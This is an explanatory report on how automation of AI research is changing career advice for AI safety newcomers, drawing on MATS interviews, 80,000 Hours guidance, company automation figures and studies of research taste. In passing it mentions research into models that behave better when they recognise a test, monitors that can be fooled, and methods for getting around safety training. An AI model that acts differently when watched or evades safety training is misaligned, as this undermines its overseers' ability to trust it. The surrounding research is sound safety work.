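# Career advice for AI safety as AI research becomes automated

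## What choice does research automation pose for people entering AI safety?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially systems more capable than today's. Its technical researchers test whether models mislead users, trace which computations inside a neural network produce a given answer, and develop training methods and monitors that keep models within the limits their developers set. Since about 2023, the organisations that advise, train and fund newcomers to this work have had to consider research automation, which is the use of AI systems to do AI research, from writing code and running experiments to choosing what to study. A research career takes years to build. If AI systems take over much of the work in that time, some of the skills newcomers start learning today will be of little use by the time they have learned them, and advisers have to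 tell them which skills those are.

AI safety research involves several kinds of work. Suppose a team suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Someone has to judge whether the question deserves several months of work. Designing the experiment might mean writing two sets of prompts, one resembling tests and the other ordinary use, choosing a measure of good behaviour, and finding a way to rule out that differences in wording explain the result. Running it means writing code, paying for computing time and fixing whatever breaks. Checking the result can take longer than running the experiment, because a large difference in behaviour between the two sets of prompts may come from a bug. Throughout, someone has to divide up the tasks, help colleagues who get stuck and stop the project if it isn't making progress. In a small group one person may do all of this, while the big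 AI companies employ separate scientists, engineers and managers.

A newcomer can prepare for research automation by developing three main kinds of skill. *Hands-on depth* is skill in building and running experiments oneself, including programming and machine-learning engineering. *Research management* is skill in organising and supporting research done by other people, AI agents or both. (A research agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step research tasks with little human help.) *Research taste* is the ability to pick promising questions, scope projects well and judge which results matter. Most jobs call for more than one of these, but someone with a year to train cannot devote the whole year to each.

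### Who gives the advice

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a non-profit that gives one-to-one career advice, runs a job board and a podcast, and headhunts for organisations it thinks important. It has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In 2025, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that nearly all its new effort would go to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

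MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, trains researchers directly. Its fellows spend 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, working under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or from a research group, and about three quarters stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. At the start of 2026, MATS reported having trained 446 fellows over four years with more than 100 mentors, and said about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. Each fellow also gets a research manager, so MATS itself hires people for one of the skills in question. It calls the kinds of researcher the field needs iterators, connectors and amplifiers.

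Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It has given more than $4 billion across all its causes. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds both MATS and 80,000 Hours.

When a funder and two of its grantees agree about what people should learn, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected sources. MATS also draws its mentors from the companies and institutes that later hire its fellows. This gives it good information about what those employers want now, but may make it less independent of their assumptions about what they will want in three years.

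### How far automation has come by late 2026

AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's Claude models accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google DeepMind, AI writes over 75% of production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did around three quarters or more of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

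However, around 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If this percentage and the percentage of mostly AI-written changes count the same changes, then at least 79% of all changes were mostly written by AI but still needed repeated human involvement.

Whether this speeds up research as a whole is harder to tell. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. These could both be true, since AI may help to train and debug a better model without measurably speeding up the whole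 process from idea to release. But the October finding deserves more weight as a measurement because it comes from a formal risk assessment, while Kavukcuoglu made his remark in an interview.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents do little planning, because OpenAI counted tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) and a decision takes far fewer words than a program. Better evidence that agents still rely on people is that, in the six months before the post, over half of the successful tasks that would take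 a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

The closest outside look at the speed of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check part of the case. The finding still changed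 the views of people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Which parts of the work remain

For a newcomer, the agents' average speed matters less than which tasks they do well. Anthropic separates engineering from research, and within each it separates carrying out a task from choosing the goal. Agents are already ahead of people at carrying out tasks. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 reached about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

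It is less clear how well AI agents choose what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions, picked because the researcher was about to go down an unhelpful path. It showed models only the work up to that point and had another model judge whose next step was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the agents can now usually improve on a researcher's poor choices but not on strong ones, at least for small decisions inside a project that a person had already chosen.

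Results on whole projects are similarly mixed. Anthropic had a group of agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open safety problem. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

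Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They asked the agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This result covers only one technique, in an early version of the test. But the agents were measured against an invention good enough to publish, while Anthropic's were measured against a week of work by two people, which may explain much of the gap between 15% and 97%.

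Anthropic concludes that research taste and judgment remain a human advantage "for now", but that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire.

### Why the three preparations compete, and why they need each other

One vision of automated research has circulated among alignment researchers since January 2025, when agents could do far less. In it, a laboratory runs a fleet of specialised agents. Some review the literature, some prove theorems or propose hypotheses, and others run thousands of slight variations of an experiment in parallel, most of which fail. Each human researcher becomes something like the director of a small institute, whose agents pursue agreed objectives on their own, report progress and ask for guidance. The argument rests on an analogy with factories, which broke crafts into steps rather than building mechanical craftsmen, and then had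 to invent new forms of management and quality control. On this view, people and institutions that know how to organise agents will be scarce, so newcomers should begin practising immediately, starting from an existing workflow and tolerating early mistakes.

Much of that has happened. OpenAI's researchers increasingly run four or more agents at a time, and by August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI services a day. Newcomers can practise on a comparable scale. MATS offers fellows on its technical tracks in early 2027 a compute budget of up to $16,000 a month, compared with $12,000 for the whole 12 weeks in the summer of 2026. That money presumably has to cover experiments as well as agents.

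There is therefore a straightforward case for learning to manage AI agents straight away. Agents get cheaper and better each month, and writing training code by hand is the skill they are replacing fastest. One Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any code. Someone who practises splitting problems into tasks and reviewing the results, instead of learning to write that code, is learning the job as it is now done.

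But reviewing the results takes knowledge. When an agent reports that a monitor catches 95% of bad behaviour, its supervisor has to know how that number could be wrong. Test examples may have leaked into the training data, or the monitor may have learned to spot a formatting quirk instead of bad behaviour. People have mostly learned this by making the mistakes themselves. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, which makes people who can check work quickly and well more valuable.

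Taste depends on experience too. Anthropic says its staff usually begin by carrying out tasks that someone else has specified, later receive a goal and design their own approach, and at the most senior level decide which problems are worth working on. Each stage prepares a person for the next, and agents are now taking over the first. Some of the informal teaching that goes with that stage is disappearing as well. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them, because researchers now take such problems to agents.

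Agents may also shorten the time it takes to learn to do research. A beginner who once finished two experiments in a month might now finish twenty, and so test ten times as many hunches. That would build research taste faster, provided the beginner predicts the results beforehand and examines the failures closely instead of simply accepting the agent's summary. Taste and the ability to execute also depend on each other. A superb engineer with poor taste can now produce useless results several times faster, and a researcher with excellent ideas who cannot organise either people or agents will see few of them tested.

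How newcomers should divide their time depends on how much experimental work they need to do themselves before they can reliably judge work by other people or agents, and on how long their judgement will stay better than the agents' own. Nobody has measured either well. If they expect that lead to last ten years, they have time for a long apprenticeship, but if they expect two, they have to start directing agents while still learning what good work looks like.

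## Which skills do safety employers want, according to MATS?

Employers also have to guess how long human judgement will remain better than AI agents'. In early 2024 and again in the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed employers about the people they need.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (May 2024), yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. They wanted to test the common claim that AI safety's greatest shortage is of research leaders. The interviews supported this only partly, mainly for mid-sized groups, where soft skills still often mattered more than big ideas.

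They sorted researchers into three types. *Iterators* are strong empirical researchers who run many experiments quickly and push an existing agenda forward. The authors' main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic. *Connectors*, such as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, link theory to experiment and start new agendas. *Amplifiers* know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing people and projects, or communicating. Different employers wanted different types:

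| Kind of employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, as its funders see it | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies wanted people who could clear their backlog of experiments. Small groups had usually formed around one Connector's idea, so they needed people to carry it out and had little need for a second visionary. As a group approached 20 people, its founders could no longer manage everyone, and it began to want Amplifiers.

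A ranking like this doesn't distinguish how many people an employer wants in a role from how much it wants one more. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the most important role the team was trying to fill. One author replied that each manager lets a team take on five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need managers badly without needing many. Interviewees had often asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

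The low demand for Connectors is harder to interpret. Another reader compared asking employers how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. People who are good at starting agendas also tend to start organisations, so they seldom fill vacancies, and a survey of existing employers will miss most of their value.

The types correspond roughly to the three preparations. Iterators match hands-on depth, Amplifiers match research management and Connectors match research taste, though this last match is the loosest. Experienced Iterators also have taste, since they can predict how an experiment will turn out and know what they will run next as soon as computing time comes free. Connectors can also design and run experiments. An employer who asks for taste may therefore want an experienced Iterator. Some growing groups found that people with strong vision and taste were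 worse at compromise. When they hired managers, these groups required collaborative skills and treated taste as a bonus, because their existing leaders could supply it.

### What employers expected by the end of 2025

In a follow-up for MATS, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical employers still preferred Iterators, but their main difficulty was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops. Organisations with money were therefore hiring only people who needed almost no supervision, and relying on references from trusted colleagues. Some found that even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

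Employers also expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. They expected to place more value on taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems.

Interviewees said that senior engineers got much more out of coding agents than beginners did, even though the agents supply the skill beginners lack. Senior engineers noticed when code was badly designed and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent wrote, and someone had to rewrite it later. Suppose an agent copies a data-loading function instead of reusing the original. The code runs, but months later a colleague fixes a mistake in one version, and half the team's experiments keep using the uncorrected one. An experienced engineer would have objected to the copy immediately. Teichman concluded that automation may raise the bar for human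 contribution, because more of a person's value now lies in checking.

### Will Connectors or Amplifiers gain more?

A majority of the technical organisations in those interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the daily work of running experiments. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, made a different forecast in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He thought Amplifiers would probably be most in demand within a year or two, because coding agents reduce the technical skill a person needs to contribute, so management and people skills become the constraint. He said everyone still wanted to hire Iterators, but those who did not learn to manage people and AI systems would be "left in the lurch". Kidd added that this forecast depended on his expectations of AI progress,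 and that actual progress might be slower or more uneven.

Both forecasts can be right. The employers predicted that demand for Connectors would rise from a low starting point, which it could do without becoming the highest, while Kidd predicted which type would be most in demand. If more Connectors started organisations, more organisations would also grow to the size at which they need Amplifiers. Kidd also said that Iterators would make up the majority of future hiring, which fits his forecast if "most in demand" means hardest to find relative to the need.

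The two forecasts conflict if agents replace junior staff instead of working alongside them. A manager who makes room for ten more Iterators is very valuable to a group that wants to hire them, but a Connector who can give the same experiments to agents needs neither the Iterators nor the manager. So Kidd's forecast holds only if safety teams keep adding people or if skill at managing people carries over to managing agents. Teams were adding people in January, when, by Kidd's account, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and the non-profit FAR AI was doubling. There is much less evidence that the skill carries over. Employers' complaints about bad AI-written code suggest that directing agents takes a good deal of engineering judgement, which an excellent manager of people may not have.

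### How juniors can acquire taste

People usually acquired taste by doing the work that agents are now taking over. Iterators, as yams and colleagues described them in 2024, develop taste by running many experiments while following the field's debates. At first they work on whatever they have heard is useful, and later they become more discerning. Even inexperienced Iterators were useful to a team with many experiments to run, so employers had a reason to pay them while they learned.

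That reason is getting weaker. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel recalls a successful junior researcher who had decided that everyone else was smarter, and so resolved to get very good at running experiments quickly. Anyone who can prompt a language model can now do the same. In the Anthropic experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents outdid two human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents made many attempts at a fixed problem, which is close to an Iterator's job description. Agents studied by Chen, Wen and Kirchner proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, and the strongest methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

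One response is to concentrate on people who already have taste. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted in March that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, while people would keep judging what to study for at least 18 months. Africa therefore wanted the field to stop funding capacity to implement ideas and instead invest in senior researchers. This makes sense over 18 months, but over ten years the field would lose experienced researchers without having trained their successors. Africa also allows that taste may be mostly reasoning and search, in which case AI systems could acquire it suddenly and the successors would matter less.

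In advice published in 2025, a MATS mentor says that research taste is mostly learned, but slowly, because it can take months to find out whether a project was worth starting, while a bug may show up in minutes. The mentor advises beginners to practise the skills with quick feedback first, on throwaway projects of one to five days, and to use other people's ideas, for instance by extending a published paper. Meanwhile, they can learn taste from a mentor of their own. Before asking which of two experiments to run, they predict the mentor's answer and reasons, then investigate any difference. They can also practise on papers by guessing the method and results before reading on.

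Throwaway projects were never useful to employers, so they remain nearly as useful for practice when an agent can do them better. But beginners still need money to live on while they do them, and the fastest way to learn requires mentors, who are in short supply. MATS can only partly meet these needs. In 2024, its staff wrote that they did better by selecting applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than by training even a very fast learner from scratch.

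The same mentor advises people to use language models heavily, but to write the code themselves when the aim is to learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this kind of learning in a randomised trial with 52 developers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's main concepts. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin credit the other group's better scores to running into errors and resolving them alone.

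Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on the pattern of use. Those who let it write or debug the code for them averaged between 24% and 39%. These comparisons are shaky because they split about 26 people across six patterns of use. People also chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have chosen better. The trial lasted only about an hour and used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, a much weaker tool than current agents. Still, the main result comes from a randomised comparison, and people need to be able to read and debug code to catch an agent's mistakes.

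It is less clear how much taste anyone can learn from a single mentor. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model. Before any discussion, their preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, their strongly confident preferences agreed 68% of the time. The 68% figure compares researchers from different pairs, so partners persuading each other cannot explain the whole rise. This fits the 2024 study's observation that Connectors mature by debating regularly with a wide circle of informed people.

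Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. They estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77%, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60% and most models did little better than chance. People therefore still had a lead on clear cases in August 2026, although with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. But experienced researchers disagreed so often before discussion that an employer who praises a candidate's taste may partly be praising someone who shares the employer's opinions.

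### How much weight the interviews can bear

Both MATS studies summarise impressions without giving counts, and MATS does not say how large a majority expected Connectors to gain value. MATS also chose whom to interview, and the 2024 interviewees spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check whether other employers would have answered differently.

MATS trains the people it reports a need for, and it describes its own staff as mostly Amplifiers. In his January interview, Kidd invited Amplifiers to apply for jobs there. Even so, some of its findings are critical of MATS itself. The 2024 study concluded that MATS and similar programmes were attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. In February 2026, Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that relatively few MATS alumni had gone into Amplifier roles, and that the field had no clear way to produce Amplifiers.

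The forecasts deserve less trust than the reports of current needs. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future demand did not consistently agree. When a reader asked how well that year's findings had held up, Teichman said MATS had not expressly assessed them. His impression was that they were "directionally correct", and he suggested checking again in two years. He also reported that AI companies still wanted Iterators but now also wanted some of the Connector's abilities, or at least "extreme research taste". If so, the most useful finding for a newcomer may be that employers increasingly want two of the types in one person.

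### What MATS changed in its own programme

At the start of 2026, some MATS streams still used coding tests that detected AI use, so Kidd advised applicants to research-heavy streams to be able to code without AI "at least for the time being". He said some companies had already changed their interviews to allow AI assistance.

The autumn 2026 cohort was the first with a track for founders, field-builders and general managers. MATS writes in *Founding and Field-Building* that high-impact organisations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling", and that there are more promising ideas than managers to take them up. Fellows may start a company, run a headhunting project or build AI tools for safety researchers. The track provides some of the training for Amplifiers that Kidd had found missing, but not all of it is for beginners. One stream asks for experience such as scaling a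 startup as an early employee, five years of above-average progress at a top consultancy, or leading a research fellowship.

MATS raised its compute budgets twice. In January, it offered $12,000 for a whole programme, and Kidd said that most fellows spent far less than that. MATS then offered $8,000 a month for the ten-week autumn programme. For early 2027, it kept that amount for non-technical tracks and raised the maximum for technical tracks to $16,000 a month. MATS did not explain the increases in its announcements. It also moved to three cohorts a year, saying it aimed to expand capacity for research and training.

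In August 2026, MATS launched a Residency that will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months each. One of its three tracks is for Connectors' work, which is starting a new research agenda or an organisation to pursue one. Another helps researchers from neighbouring fields move into AI safety, but MATS warns that it is not designed for people new to research.

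## What does 80,000 Hours tell people to learn, and how quickly?

80,000 Hours also advises people who are years away from a programme like MATS, so it has to say how long to train as well as what to learn.

### Leads, contributors and the PhD

80,000 Hours' guide to technical work is *AI safety technical research*, which Benjamin Hilton wrote and then recorded for a podcast as *Career review* (2023). Hilton distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, set direction and manage a team, from contributors, who carry out the research. He thinks that leads probably have more impact, but that a person's fit for the role matters more than which role it is. In experimental work, leads program less and need stronger research taste, while contributors have to be very good programmers.

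Hilton advises people aiming at either role to become really good software engineers. He also reports two employers' tests of readiness. Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library in a few weeks. Agents can now do much of this work, so an employer learns less from either test than it did in 2023.

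80,000 Hours says in the guide that these jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers. It has edited the page since 2023, so this point may be newer than the rest, but employers similarly told MATS that they had too few people to supervise juniors.

A PhD takes four to six years, and Hilton sees its main benefit as practice in setting and pursuing one's own research agenda. Most research leads have a PhD. He thought AI might plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s, but argued that this should have little effect on whether to do a PhD. In his view, the benefit of choosing a path that suits you outweighs the harm from delay, and uncertainty about when such AI will arrive reduces the expected loss from waiting. Students can also do useful research during the PhD and drop out if time turns out to be short.

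When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AGI in 2025, it thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It has since changed that to "within the next decade", and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

### Which skills gain value

In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), co-founder Benjamin Todd set out which skills workers in general should learn. He began with bank tellers. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average American branch from 21 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for about two decades. It fell only when online banking replaced most of what tellers did. Todd concluded that automating part of a job tends to make the remaining work more valuable, but that the job loses value once nearly all of it is automated.

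He expects a skill to gain most in value if it has four properties: it is hard for AI, people need it to put AI to use, people want far more of what it produces, and few others can learn it quickly. Tailoring bespoke Neapolitan suits is hard for AI to copy, but better AI does not increase the need for it. Preparing tax returns lacks the third property, since people file one return a year however cheap the service becomes.

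Management does well on all four. It involves long, messy tasks, and people want a human to take responsibility for the result. The more agents an organisation runs, the more there is to oversee. Todd also mentioned evidence that good managers of people are better at managing teams of AI agents, though he gave no figures.

Todd made a similar case for research taste. AI companies improve their models by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check immediately. Nobody can check that quickly whether a research direction was worth a year's work, and there is no large record of good researchers making such choices. He therefore called taste and conceptual insight "the ultimate data-poor, messy, long-horizon tasks". Experts with taste are also the people who can oversee AI systems, so he expected demand for these experts to grow as the systems spread.

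However, Todd recommended this route only to people who can reach the forefront fast enough and stay there, because the standard for real expertise rises as AI improves. That rules out many newcomers, since someone who improves every year can still fall further behind the agents. An employer has little reason to pay for judgement that is good by human standards but worse than a model's.

Todd was much less sure about coding. It is what AI does best, and its quick feedback makes it easy to train models on, but cheaper software might also increase demand for people who can build it. He suggested that a month or two of learning to code may have become more valuable, even if years of study have become less so. Two months is probably too little for safety research. It may be enough to start instructing agents, but the senior engineers in MATS's interviews got more out of agents because they could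 recognise bad design, which takes longer to learn.

Todd advised caution about long training, such as PhDs and medicine. He still accepted one or two years of study, and said a PhD could make sense for people who expect slower AI progress, can do useful work during the PhD, or lack other options.

This only partly contradicts Hilton, who was mainly asking how much good a student fails to do while studying. Useful research during the PhD is a fair answer to that. Todd was asking whether the skill will still be worth having at the end, and good fit is a weaker answer to his question because a person can be well suited to work that AI has taken over. The option to drop out answers both questions, provided students notice in time that they should leave and are willing to do so.

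### Managers, and a three-month route

In January 2026, the 80,000 Hours newsletter *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* advised people who already have work experience. It called research management a substantial bottleneck. These jobs require some familiarity with safety research, but people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. According to the newsletter, project managers, people managers and executive coaches could all do the job well without being great researchers. It also said that the field lacked executives, and that someone who had managed and grown a team of more than 30 could be very useful even without much AI experience.

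The newsletter also called for more mid-career professionals, because organisations that delegate work to AI will depend on experienced managers to check the output and coordinate people and agents. This job differs from that of an executive coach who helps researchers when they are stuck or overcommitted, because checking an agent's experiment takes technical knowledge. The newsletter reports a conversation with Kidd, so it is not independent confirmation of MATS's findings, although 80,000 Hours said other leaders in the field had told it similar things.

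In a May interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Todd discussed how quickly people should act and described three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

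Todd suggested that most people plan for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. Some people argue for planning as if the fastest scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter more. Todd counters that newcomers can do little in that scenario, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore advised younger people to give more weight to the middle scenario and build career capital. Established people have less to gain from further preparation, so in his view they can concentrate on the fastest scenario.

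Todd also described a three-month route into the field. It starts with a crash course in the main problems and organisations. People then choose a broad kind of work and ask those already doing it how to become the best possible candidate within three months. They apply widely for jobs and fellowships and, if they have time, complete a project they can show to employers. Todd advises those who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, for instance at a startup or in government. For the detailed steps, Qureshi recommends *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours.

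Three months can be enough for people who already have a skill to find out where the field needs it, which fits the operations, communications and policy jobs Todd emphasised in the interview. It is far too short to develop deep hands-on experience or research taste from scratch, so the route mostly leads would-be researchers to a fellowship or to the longer training Todd had warned about.

### Would a PhD begun now finish in time?

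Todd cited a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic that AI research and development has a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2028. Todd thought many people at the leading companies would agree. Some forecasters with good track records had told him in February that there was a 10% chance of it happening in 2026.

A five-year PhD started in autumn 2026 would end in autumn 2031. Clark's forecast implies a 40% chance that automation has not arrived by the end of 2028. It could still arrive after that but before the PhD ends, so the chance that the PhD ends first is at most 40%.

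A rough estimate is much lower. It assumes that the monthly chance of automation stays constant until automation happens. In May 2026, the end of 2028 was about 32 months away and autumn 2031 was about 64, twice as far. If the chance of reaching the end of 2028 without automation is 40%, the chance of reaching autumn 2031 without it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. For a one-year course ending in autumn 2027, the same method gives 63%.

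A PhD can be worthwhile even if the student doesn't finish before AI research is automated. A student who leaves in 2029 may have done good research and had nearly three years of practice at choosing questions. Finishing before automation isn't enough on its own, because a student who graduates only six months before it has little time to use the training.

Kidd plans by later dates. In January, he told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS treats 2033 as a reasonable median for AGI, with a 20% chance by 2028. If 2033 were also the median date for automated research, a student finishing a PhD in 2031 would have a better than even chance of graduating before research was automated.

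But the two forecasts are about different events. Clark's is about AI systems doing AI research. Kidd took his dates from the forecasting site Metaculus and tied them to whether an AI can pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to tell it from a person. Laboratories could automate most of their research years before any system passed that test, so 60% for one event and 20% for the other can both be right. Clark's event matters more to a prospective PhD student. Kidd's dates are still useful for deciding what MATS should prepare for, and he puts most weight on what might happen before 2033.

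### Can AI have research taste?

The case for a long apprenticeship depends heavily on Todd's claim that taste will be among the last skills AI acquires. Several experiments are relevant to this claim, though they test different parts of taste.

The simplest part is predicting which of two ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a paper from June 2025, describes a test built from published conference papers. The task was to look at two research ideas, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training, and pick the one that had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search the literature and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the base model's training data ended. It was right 77% of the time. Off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance,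 even with the same search tool. On questions about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and beat a group of human experts by a large margin (the researchers recruited 25 experts in all).

This weakens the claim that there is little data for learning taste. Published papers contain thousands of outcomes that a model can learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses similar pairs from public leaderboards to train far smaller models, with 8 billion parameters. However, neither papers nor leaderboards show whether a benchmark was worth improving on, and researchers seldom publish their failures.

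In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a larger part of the job. They gave each model a fixed research problem and had it design a series of experiments, learning from each result. The same separate coding agent always wrote and ran the code, so that a model could not score well just by being a better programmer. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours overall.

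The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They measured taste by the computing time needed to reach a given score, so a model that needs 20 hours of computing where the expert needs 40 has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Among leading models, this measure of taste had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

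Using the best human attempt makes the standard harder to beat, but Jaffe and Sherburn barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. A newcomer will compete with the help of AI agents, and the test did not measure how much a person working with agents adds. Final scores also improved much more slowly than speed. They doubled about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and Todd himself predicts that AI will learn fast under those conditions.

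The models also did not choose the problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models' ability to do this in political economy by comparing their ideas with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly did not pick better questions. In Owen and Bye's test, agents achieved 15% of the gain from a human invention, which also suggests that they do less well when they have to find the idea themselves.

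In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. The comparison is useful for testing whether models think as a research community does, but less useful for testing whether they think well, because a proposal better than anything published in 2026 would count as a miss. Baig and colleagues found that models were worse than experienced safety researchers at judging proposals, but their study has a similar weakness because it scored the models against human preferences.

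Models are therefore already very good at planning experiments on a problem with a clear score. There is less evidence that people still choose problems better, and it relies more on comparison with what people already prefer. Hilton and Todd use "research taste" for both abilities, but a newcomer has much less reason to count on skill at planning experiments.

### How far to trust the forecasts

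Todd (2026) later compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened. This October review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

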